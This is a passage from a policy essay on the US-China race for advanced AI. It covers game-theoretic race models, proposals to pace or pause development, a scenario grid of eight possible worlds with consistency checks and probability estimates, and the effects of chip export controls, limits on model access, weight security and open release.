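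If every lab published its findings immediately, the others could copy them, so no lab could get ahead and this race would end. Each lab's research would also advance the other two, so each lab would have to consider all the danger its research added. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real developers publish late, keep some findings secret and have foreign rivals who read what they publish, so openness in practice would have a much smaller effect.

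The labs in Gan's model also spend a fixed share of their compute on safety. Racing makes them more dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research before very capable systems arrive. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, competitors can cut safety to improve their chance of winning. Real companies could both shorten the time for safety research and cut safety.

A promise by one company to slow down would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would only partly match the slowdown. A promise that doesn't cover speed would do nothing to slow the race in Gan's model. Gan's example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

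Zhang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that developers invest too little. They estimate that a small improvement in a model is worth 17 percent more to society than to its developer, because customers get much of the benefit. The studies disagree because Zhang and colleagues leave out the risk of catastrophe and Gan leaves out the benefits to customers. If the risk is more than slight, Gan's conclusion deserves more weight, though the size of the effect depends on numbers nobody has measured.

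Rivalry can also change how far the frontier goes before anyone stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms advance at a fixed speed and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. Suppose a month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still, but add a 2 percent chance of disaster. The firm would carry on. Once a month of progress adds a 4 percent chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

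If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm would overestimate the gain from pulling ahead. The longer each firm takes to notice that the other has stopped, the further past this upper limit they may go.

### The 2026 debate over slowing down

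At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess risks and allow outside testing, and under which the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

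The main objection to slowing AI development is that rivals would catch up. A company that slows down may lose customers, and a country that slows its companies may lose its lead. The risk is greater if followers can close the gap quickly, which depends partly on how easy AI is to copy.

In the earlier example, the leader gains 0.5 points a month and then stops, and the follower takes 9.2 months to catch up. If the follower had always copied twice as fast, it would have been closer when the leader stopped and would have caught up in 4.6 months.

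In Gan's full model of two countries, a leader that halts keeps its lead for 12 months. This rises to almost 15 months if the follower copies half as fast, and to 13.5 if the follower's own research slows by a quarter. The 4.4-month figure is for a follower that has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, so it shows the danger of a follower gaining chips. China has much less compute than the United States, so 12 months is probably the better guide for now, unless someone steals the leader's model.

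On these numbers, the United States would keep its lead despite a 90-day wait. In the simple example, even a leader that halted completely for three months after every six months of progress would stay ahead indefinitely, though its lead would vary between about 0.8 and 1.8 points instead of staying at three. Amodei's proposal is milder, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

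A leader that stays ahead can still make the world less safe by slowing down. Gan tests a similar rule, under which developers must do their research with a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent if one ignores the follower, but with a follower racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous systems with less safety research.

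A rule that spreads the delay over the whole takeoff does better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the global chance falls to 41 percent, so the case for pacing is stronger when the slowdown starts early. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, which may not be true.

### How long could a joint pause last?

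A joint pause avoids the objection about rivals if both sides keep to it, since the gap stays the same while safety research continues. But one side might secretly resume. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program started later would close the same gap in less time. The other country would then have less time to notice and respond, and would need more monitoring to deter cheating.

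The table follows Gan's main example. The last column shows how much the agreement is worth to each country after it pays for monitoring, on a scale where racing is worth 1.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this until month 31.8, and doubling it means the countries never agree. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, it can last until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't start unless the cost of monitoring falls.

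Gan chose how much the countries value survival and control, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still complete the takeoff first. A government that cared only about who finished first would have less to fear from cheating and might accept a longer pause.

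The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, more than three times as long as Gan's example allows. Much cheaper monitoring might make a pause that long possible. The two countries could also agree to stop adding chips, which would keep the time needed to catch up from shrinking.

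## Which combinations of speed, copying and rival strategy are coherent?

All eight worlds are possible, but the usual links between speed, copying and strategy make World One (superintelligence, hard catch-up, China racing) and World Eight (bounded AI, easy catch-up, China not racing) more likely than the rest. In each of the other six, one answer doesn't fit with the other two. How unlikely that makes them depends largely on whether fast progress makes copying harder or easier.

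### Checking the answers in pairs

The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis, in which planners list a problem's main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then look for combinations that make sense. The number of combinations grows quickly, so planners check pairs of values instead. If two values can't occur together, planners can discard every combination that contains both. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, illustrates this with a model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. The model has 768 combinations but only 144 pairs of values.

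Zwicky graded each pair as possible or impossible. Ritchey adds a middle grade for pairs that could occur but seem unlikely, and warns planners to grade only direct links. If two uncertainties affect each other only through a third, grading that pair too counts the same constraint twice and may rule out combinations that could happen. Fast progress, for example, may encourage China to race partly by making copying harder. Speed and strategy still need their own grade, because being a month behind also matters more when AI is advancing quickly, however long copying takes.

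The table grades all 12 pairs of answers according to the usual links.

| Pair of answers | Grade | Reason or main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard catch-up | Good fit | Automated research extends a secret lead |
| Superintelligence, easy catch-up | Strained | Needs the leader to release its best models or lose them to thieves |
| Bounded AI, hard catch-up | Strained | Followers gain on a frontier that has stalled |
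| Bounded AI, easy catch-up | Good fit | Nothing new appears for followers to chase |
| Superintelligence, racing | Good fit | Each month behind is costly |
| Superintelligence, not racing | Strained | Needs a China that doubts the forecast or lacks chips |
| Bounded AI, racing | Strained | Needs a China that overestimates the prize |
| Bounded AI, not racing | Good fit | Being behind costs little |
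| Hard catch-up, racing | Good fit | Applies when secrecy is the obstacle |
| Hard catch-up, not racing | Strained | Natural if a chip shortage is the obstacle |
| Easy catch-up, racing | Strained | Makes sense if even a short delay is dangerous |
| Easy catch-up, not racing | Good fit | Copying is cheaper than discovery |

No pair is impossible, so the check removes none of the eight worlds. Ritchey reports that 1 to 10 percent of combinations remain in most models, but that far more often remain in models of the distant future, because planners can't confidently exclude much. Worlds One and Eight contain no strained pairs, and the other six contain two each. In World Two, for example, China's choice not to race forms a strained pair with both superintelligence and hard catch-up, which fit each other well.

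### Following a world as it changes

A method called cross-impact balances can show what a strained world would turn into, which pairwise grades can't do because they have no direction. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. Experts score how strongly each possible answer promotes or hinders every other answer, usually from −3 to +3, and then add up the scores.

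*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives the example of five people who each agree with a statement, disagree or don't care. A combination of opinions is consistent only if no one is pushed more strongly towards a different opinion than towards their own. Helen agrees, which pushes Tom towards agreeing with a strength of 3. Max disagrees, which pushes Tom the other way with a strength of 2. If Tom doesn't care, the combination is inconsistent, because the influences on him favour agreeing by 1. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent.

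Moving each person to the opinion with the highest score, then repeating the calculation, shows where an inconsistent combination leads. The repetition is needed because each change may alter which opinion scores highest for someone else. In the example, the group settles after five rounds. Tom starts out indifferent, switches to agreeing and ends up disagreeing, so the first change is a poor guide to the outcome.

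The same procedure works for the three uncertainties. Suppose all six links have the usual signs and a strength of 1. In World Two, superintelligence and hard catch-up each push China towards racing, for a total of 2. China starts to race, and World Two becomes World One. The middle column of the table shows the result for each world under these assumptions.

| World | With all six links | If nothing can change how far AI gets |
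|---|---|---|
| One | Stable | Stable |
| Two | Becomes One | Becomes One |
| Three | Becomes One | Becomes One |
| Four | Becomes Eight | Balanced |
| Five | Becomes One | Balanced |
| Six | Becomes Eight | Becomes Eight |
| Seven | Becomes Eight | Becomes Eight |
| Eight | Stable | Stable |

Two results in the middle column are hard to believe. World Four becomes World Eight because investors withdraw and nobody races, so AI never reaches superintelligence. World Five becomes World One because rivals race and catching up is hard, which turns bounded AI into superintelligence. Rivalry and money can change how fast AI advances, but probably not whether superintelligence is possible. The right-hand column therefore keeps the ceiling on progress fixed.

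In Worlds Four and Five, China's reasons to race and to wait are then equally strong. In World Four, fast progress is a reason to race and easy copying is a reason to wait. If the speed of progress matters more, China starts racing and World Four becomes World Three. The leader then guards its models more closely, which makes copying harder and turns World Three into World One. Under the same assumption, China stops racing in World Five because the prize is limited, which produces World Six. Copying then becomes easier, which produces World Eight.

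These results depend on the assumed scores and could change with different ones. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists as one of the method's limitations that it studies "mental models of reality" rather than reality. Because there are only six links, anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and redo the sums by hand.

### Worlds One and Eight

In World One, the speed of progress, the difficulty of copying and China's strategy fit together. Automated research extends the leader's advantage, China can't copy the results, and the harm of being behind gives China a reason to race. If the United States reaches superintelligence first, Sullivan and Feldman expect that it might have a narrow window in which it would have to decide whether to stop others from getting there.

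World One could also end earlier if the leader got so far ahead that racing no longer seemed worthwhile to China. China might then try sabotage, or it might wait, which would turn World One into World Two.

World Eight is easier to sustain because no one gains much by leaving it. Copying is easy, being a few months behind does little harm, and rivals would soon copy the results of a country that spent heavily on the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman expect open-source models to dominate in this world. Its main weakness is that people could be wrong about the limit on AI progress. A new method that restarted rapid progress would turn World Eight into World Four, and China would have to decide again whether to race.

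### Worlds Two and Seven, where China's strategy is out of step

In World Two, the United States gets a monopoly on superintelligence because China isn't racing and can't easily catch up. If China started racing "overnight" after an American breakthrough, as Sullivan and Feldman expect, World Two would soon stop describing China's strategy. That might happen even before the United States succeeded, since a rival can decide to race as soon as it thinks a fast takeoff is likely enough. Chinese companies reportedly began trying to match Claude Mythos Preview within months of its announcement.

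However, China would need time to build data centres after deciding to race. If catching up is very hard, China might already have lost by the time it entered the race, and the American monopoly (World One) could continue for years. China might also fail to notice the breakthrough if the leader used its best model only for internal research.

World Two lasts longest if China wants to race but can't. A severe chip shortage makes it hard for China to catch up and lowers its chance of winning, which removes one of the two strained pairs. The other remains, because China would still have a strong reason to look for a way around the shortage.

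World Seven has the opposite problem. China races for the frontier even though AI is bounded and easy to copy, so it pays for discoveries that it could soon copy cheaply and that bring no lasting advantage. Sullivan and Feldman describe the competition in this world mainly as a contest to spread AI systems abroad. A country can compete in that contest with copied models, so China could do well in it without racing for the frontier, as in World Eight.

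In World Seven, China might still do frontier research to be self-reliant or to keep its researchers' skills current, and this could look like racing to outsiders for a long time. Without such reasons, World Seven should become World Eight once China realises that the prize is small.

### Worlds Three and Six, where copying is out of step

World Three combines superintelligence, easy copying and a China that races. Sullivan and Feldman explain why a country might race even if it could copy. If it let others reach superintelligence first, it would be vulnerable for a time, and if progress kept compounding, the first to arrive would also be the first to advance further. World Three is therefore coherent, because the speed of progress is enough reason to race even when copying is easy.

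The weak point of World Three is its assumption that copying stays easy. If the leader kept its newest models private, World Three would become World One. World Three could last if theft remained easy or if someone kept publishing models close to the frontier, provided that the copiers had enough chips to use them. If easy copying drove private investors away, governments would have to pay for the race.

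In World Six, the United States has a comfortable lead in bounded AI, and China doesn't race. This lead should shrink once the frontier stalls, and World Six would then become World Eight.

That could take much longer if the obstacle is manufacturing. Engineers have understood jet engines for decades, yet few countries can build the best ones. If advanced AI continued to depend on chips that China couldn't make or buy, World Six could last until Chinese chip factories caught up.

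### Worlds Four and Five, where the pace of progress is out of step

Sullivan and Feldman call World Four a "fleeting unipolar window". The United States reaches superintelligence alone, but others can follow quickly once they try. Waiting makes sense for China only if it believes that a few months without superintelligence are harmless, or if it hasn't noticed how fast AI is advancing. Either position would be hard to maintain after the breakthrough. World Four would then become World Three, and perhaps World One if the United States used its lead to make copying harder.

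In World Five, the United States and China race over AI that never reaches superintelligence, and catching up stays hard. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, ruled out similar worlds when it built a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. It discarded every combination with an escalating US-China rivalry but no automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings.

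That rule doesn't exclude World Five as a whole. The think tank defined the rivalry as both governments launching projects of over $10 billion, or something similar, to gain a decisive advantage, while for Sullivan and Feldman it means only that China funds very large training runs and competing labs. AI could also automate research and still hit a limit before superintelligence. Most importantly, countries decide whether to race based on what they expect, so two governments could race for years towards a superintelligence that isn't possible.

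World Five is thus more durable than the simple scores imply, but only until people accept that AI has stalled. After that, China has less reason to race and followers begin to catch up, so the likely end point is World Eight.

### How likely is each world?

A consistency check separates stable worlds from unstable ones but doesn't give their probabilities. To estimate those, imagine a hidden scale behind each question, such as how strongly China leans towards racing. The answer depends on which side of the midpoint the true value falls. If the three scales follow normal distributions, or bell curves, and every question has even odds, then the probability of a world is

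1/8 + (± arcsin *ρ*₁ ± arcsin *ρ*₂ ± arcsin *ρ*₃) / 4π

Each *ρ* is the correlation between two of the scales. The high ends of the scales are superintelligence, hard catch-up and racing. The arcsine of each *ρ* has a plus sign if the world's answers on those two scales are both high or both low, and a minus sign otherwise. When the questions are independent, all three correlations are zero and every world has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

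Suppose that each correlation is 0.4, an illustrative value, since nobody has measured the correlations. This is a fairly modest link. Learning that AI is heading for superintelligence would raise the chance that China races from 50 to 63 percent. The arcsine of 0.4 is 0.412. World One has three plus signs, so its probability is 0.125 + 3 × 0.412/12.57, or 22.3 percent. World Two has one plus sign and two minus signs, so its probability is 9.2 percent.

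The last two columns of the table each reverse one of the three links and leave the others as they were.

| World | Independent | Usual links | Fast progress goes with easy copying | Hard copying goes with not racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12.5% | 22.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Two | 12.5% | 9.2% | 2.7% | 15.8% |
| Three | 12.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Four | 12.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 2.7% |
| Five | 12.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 2.7% |
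| Six | 12.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Seven | 12.5% | 9.2% | 2.7% | 15.8% |
| Eight | 12.5% | 22.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Reversing a single link therefore changes which worlds are rare. With the usual links, two worlds are much more likely than the other six, which are equally unlikely. If fast progress goes with easy copying instead, no world stands out, but the probability of Worlds Two and Seven falls almost to zero. In these worlds China's strategy already conflicts with the other two answers, and the reversed link makes those two conflict with each other as well. If both disputed links are reversed, Worlds Three and Six become the most likely, at 22.3 percent each.

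The three links also can't all be strong when one of them is reversed. If fast progress goes with easy copying, it rarely occurs with hard copying, so China can't reliably race whenever progress is fast and also whenever copying is hard. If the three correlations are equal in size, that size can be at most 0.5. At that limit, Worlds Two and Seven have a probability of zero and the other six have one in six each.

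The usual links are probably the best starting point for Worlds One to Four, since a takeoff driven by automated research would probably make the newest models harder to copy. The link between copying and racing is less certain, because it depends on whether secrecy or a lack of chips is the obstacle. If that correlation were zero and the other two stayed at 0.4, Worlds One and Eight would have 19.0 percent each, Worlds Four and Five 6.0 percent each, and the remaining four 12.5 percent each.

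### What the calculation leaves out

Even odds on every question make opposite worlds, such as One and Eight, equally likely. A forecaster with different odds needs to adjust the figures. For example, if they accept the usual links but think superintelligence is 80 percent likely, and keep the same chances for the other answers within each half of the grid, World One rises to 35.7 percent and Worlds Two, Three and Four to 14.8 percent each. World Eight falls to 8.9 percent and Worlds Five, Six and Seven to 3.7 percent each.

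The normal distributions also exclude effects that arise only when particular answers occur together. Assigning probabilities to eight worlds takes seven numbers. The three separate odds and three correlations provide six, and the formula sets the seventh by assumption. For example, China might race when either progress is fast or copying is hard, but give up when both are true because the leader is out of reach. That would move some probability from World One to World Two, and no choice of correlations can fully reproduce this shift.

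The 9.2 percent for World Two is the chance of finding that combination at one moment, so it also leaves out how long the combination would last. If China would start racing within weeks of an American breakthrough, a planner should expect World Two to be very brief if it occurs.

### Attempts to measure the links

Researchers have tried to describe how uncertainties about AI depend on one another, though usually for other purposes. An article on scenario planning by Convergence Analysis, a research group, reviews two of the largest attempts. In one, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties, including how quickly the technology changes, how widely it spreads and how intensely states compete. The uncertainties have 47 possible values between them, which make 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer version of morphological analysis to find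 four scenarios that best captured clusters of answers.

This measures which opinions experts hold together, which is close to measuring the links between speed, copying and rivalry but not the same. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. The opinions may also cluster because they share a source, in which case the clusters would be weak evidence of what China would do.

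*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, instead maps causes. It connects 26 uncertainties, each with its own smaller model, to the probability of an existential catastrophe, so a reader can see how a change in one place would affect the final risk. Convergence Analysis considers this approach fragile because it takes a lot of work to get right and a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture such a complex and unprecedented process.

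The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine yes-or-no questions, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. It then went through pairs and triplets of answers to reduce the 512 combinations to about ten stories. Choosing independent questions is a sensible way to get varied scenarios, but it removes many of the dependencies that matter here. For instance, the think tank left out a sudden takeoff because it classified that as a cause of other developments.

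Its reasons for discarding combinations also varied. It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse on the grounds that stories about misuse would be more useful to policymakers, and explicitly not because the combination was unlikely. It assigned no probabilities to the remaining scenarios. A combination's absence from such a set is therefore weak evidence that it won't happen.

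Conditional forecasts would measure the links more directly. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It then asked eight superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely extinction would be if each event did or didn't happen. Questions from the interviews that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025).

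The institute's forecasts link early events to extinction, so they don't provide the correlations between speed, copying and rivalry. But the method would suit the grid well. Forecasters could estimate the chance that China races if AI research is largely automated by 2030, and the chance if it isn't. The difference between the two estimates would replace one of the invented figures of 0.4. Eight people are too few to settle what the correlations are, and a Metaculus and FLI workshop on four scenarios for 2030 also had too few, with about 20 participants but an average of only five or six answers per question.

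### Should unlikely worlds stay on the grid?

One objection is that surprises matter most, and planners who discard unlikely worlds will be unprepared if one occurs. This is a good reason to keep all eight. Even with one link reversed, Worlds Two and Seven each have a chance of about one in 37, which is high for an event that could decide who controls superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments prepare for even if they think such events are unlikely.

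A consistency check can also understate risks. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) criticises versions of the method that don't use probabilities, because a cautious estimate may exceed the true risk but should never fall below it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent in World Three, where everyone has superintelligence, and 5 percent elsewhere. A planner who kept only the two stable worlds would put the risk at 5 percent. With the usual links, World Three has a probability of 9.2 percent, so the true risk is 8.2 percent.

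The scores may also be wrong. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends cross-impact balances so that planners can draw the strength of each link at random many times instead of fixing it once. This reveals futures that are rare under the central estimate but plausible if the links differ from what experts think. Ross runs one-off shocks separately, so that planners can tell whether a future depends on a shock or on a different theory of how the parts interact.

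The theft of a leading model would be a shock that could turn World One into World Three for a few months, until the stolen model went out of date, without changing the links. An error about the links would last longer. If a planner gives a 60 percent chance to the usual links and a 40 percent chance to the version in which fast progress goes with easy copying, World One has a probability of 19.7 percent, World Three 11.8 percent and World Two 6.6 percent.

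Doubt about whether the links are positive or negative moves most of the probabilities back towards 12.5 percent. A planner who had no idea of the sign of any link would give every world exactly 12.5 percent, the same as if speed, copying and strategy were independent. Treating the eight worlds as equally likely is therefore reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the links, but harder to defend for someone who agrees with Sullivan and Feldman that China would start racing overnight.

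## What do linked uncertainties imply for hedging?

If speed, copying and strategy are linked, a government should probably hedge more against World One than it would if all eight worlds were equally likely. It should also expect a policy aimed at one of the three to affect the other two, sometimes for the worse.

### The procedure for the eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to start with the world they think most likely, their base case, and check whether each policy makes sense there. Policymakers should then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Next, they should hedge by working out which policies succeed in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. The government would keep a plan ready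 for every world, and intelligence agencies would track each question and update the odds.

Most of this advice still works if the questions are linked, but choosing a base case becomes a problem. With the usual links and even odds, World One and World Eight are equally likely and every other world is much less likely, so a planner can't use the odds to choose between those two. They also require opposite policies. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", while in World Eight investment would follow expected revenue.

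### What the links do to expected losses

Suppose a country would lose 20 units if it were unprepared for World One, and a different plan would bring a benefit of 20 units, but only in World Two. The table multiplies each figure by the chance of the world it applies to.

| | Independent | Usual links | Fast progress goes with easy copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of being unprepared for World One | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
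| Expected benefit of the plan for World Two | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Insurance that costs 3 and removes the whole loss in World One looks like a bad buy if the questions are independent, but a good one under the assumptions in the other two columns.

A plan for World Two might set out how the United States would share superintelligence with its allies if it had no rival. The plan loses four-fifths of its value if fast progress tends to come with easy copying. But if copying is hard because chips are scarce, China may also be less likely to race, which would raise the plan's expected benefit to 3.2. A government that intends to keep chips scarce in China therefore has more reason to prepare for World Two than one that relies on secrecy.

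### What one signal reveals about the other questions

With a correlation of 0.4, learning for certain that copying is hard raises the chance that China races from 50 to 63 percent. Real signals are less certain. If a test of how hard copying is is right 80 percent of the time, a result of "hard" raises the chance only to 58 percent.

A second piece of news can strengthen or cancel the first. With the usual links, someone who learns that AI is heading for superintelligence and that copying is hard should put the chance that China races at 71 percent. If China is instead less likely to race when copying is hard, the chance returns to 50 percent.

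These figures apply only when a government observes something it didn't cause. If Washington makes copying hard by cutting off China's chip supply, it learns nothing about China's intentions from that difficulty, though it may change them.

| Question | Signal to track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | How much each gain in capability speeds up AI research | Developers hold most of the data |
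| Ease of copying | Months until a follower matches the leader on private tests | Unreleased models don't appear |
| Ease of copying | How many advanced chips China makes | Says little about theft or distillation |
| China's strategy | Share of its chips that go to research and large training runs | A shortage can look like a choice |

The most informative signal is probably how much AI speeds up AI research. Fast progress gives China a reason to race under every version of the links considered so far, so this signal is useful even to someone unsure which version is right. News about copying is less useful to that person. For example, someone who sees a 60 percent chance that hard copying goes with racing, and a 40 percent chance that it goes with waiting, should raise their estimate of the chance of China racing from 50 to only 53 percent on learning that copying is hard.

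Tests of hacking ability measure copying where it may matter most for security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from the British and American tests of Kimi K3 that the gap between open and closed models is real but narrowing. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a set of 41 browser flaws, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. It also completed a whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. But an open model's improvement doesn't prove that the gap is narrowing, because closed models were improving too. To find out, a government would need to repeat the same private tests on both kinds of model at regular intervals.

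### How policies move through the links

Each policy in the table has an intended effect on one question and side effects on the others.

| Policy | Ease of copying | China's reason to race | Speed of the frontier | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Falls until China can make its own chips | Waiting costs more, but winning is less likely | Little sign of harm to US chip firms | Only partly |
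| Limits on access to models | Falls for distillation | Rises | Falls if developers lose revenue | Yes, though some customers may not return |
| Open release | Rises | Falls, unless a short delay is dangerous | Uncertain | No |
| Security for model weights | Falls for theft | Rises somewhat | Falls slightly | Yes |
| US-China agreement to slow down | Catching up gets easier over time | Falls | Falls | Yes, and so can China |

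### Chip controls and China's own chips

In the short run, chip controls may discourage a race because they lower China's chance of winning. In the longer run, they may encourage one by giving China a reason to build a chip industry that nobody can cut off.

There is good evidence that China is trying to rely less on foreign technology. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the allied controls disrupted China's access to leading chips but clearly accelerated its long-standing drive for self-reliance. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* cites Morgan Stanley data showing that, of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026, about one in five aimed to fill gaps in China's supply chain. Blanding and Wen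 (2026) warn in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* that restricting a technology can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions aim to stop.

Huawei is the usual example. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology, after which it seemed headed for permanent decline. Instead, it made rapid progress towards doing without American suppliers, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

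It is less clear that China is succeeding in becoming self-sufficient in chips. Huawei admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company's new chip is due on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of over 2,000 companies will make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* calls that date "not credible" for the most advanced chips. Some of China's effort would have happened without the export controls, since Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022.

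Controls can hold China back today and also shorten the time they will work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how fast AI progresses. If a takeoff comes within a few years, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will arrive too late to matter much. If progress is slow, the controls may create a stronger competitor in exchange for a delay of little value. Sullivan and Feldman would therefore tighten controls as far as they can be enforced in World One, but think controls could even hurt the United States in World Seven, where the contest is to spread AI systems abroad.

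Controls may also make Chinese AI more open. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied code repositories for language models around four US policy announcements. The average rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week for developers the paper associates with China, and by 0.012 for those it associates with the United States. If controls cause this, a policy meant to make it harder for China to copy American AI also helps everyone else copy Chinese AI.

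However, the evidence for a causal link is weak. Jin and colleagues infer developers' nationality from the hour of the day, so they have to count developers in Europe and India as either Chinese or American. DeepSeek also released its V3 model in December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four announcements, and that release could have caused some of the activity.

The export controls don't seem to have slowed the companies that supply frontier AI developers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies from the United States and its allies and found no substantial evidence that lost sales had hurt their research. The companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending and patents more than a comparison group did, perhaps because demand for AI chips was growing so fast, so the result might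 be different in a weaker market.

Enforcement also matters, because controls with gaps can give China a reason to build its own chips without denying it American ones. Controls on physical exports did not stop Chinese companies from renting US chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring data centres abroad that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It also added licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes this as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but which the department can still revise.

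Lifting a control may not undo its effects. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* observes that when Washington has eased restrictions, Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers. A hedger who assumed that chip controls are reversible because a government can repeal them would therefore overrate them.

### Limits on access, open release and security

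Access to a model is easier to restore. In June, the Commerce Department barred unlicensed foreign use of Anthropic's models, even by the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department soon withdrew the order, as Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

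Even so, businesses and governments in allied countries had learned that they could lose access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to keep open-weight models as a backup, and many of the best ones are Chinese. An order meant to keep China from getting American AI could therefore help China win customers among America's allies.

Withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assigns a constant rate to each route to a comparable model, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release, and adds the rates together. If there were three routes and each alone would succeed after two years on average, the first success would come after eight months on average. Closing one route completely would raise that to 12 months.

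Better security for model weights helps much more when the other routes are closed. In this example, halving the rate of theft adds less than two months if all three routes are open, but two years if theft is the only one. A leader that keeps its best model for internal research should therefore spend more on security than one that sells access to everybody.

A developer can also give selected defenders a model before its public release so that they can repair weaknesses. This helps only if they finish before the release and before an adversary finds a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average and the adversary needs about a year, close to the rate Commey assumes. A three-month head start then succeeds 35 percent of the time, and an unlimited head start succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If faster progress let the adversary find a substitute within three months on average,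 even an unlimited head start would succeed only 33 percent of the time.

Open release is the hardest choice to hedge because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of openness, in which developers release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Developers who wait can still release the weights later. Waiting does little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

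### An agreement to slow down

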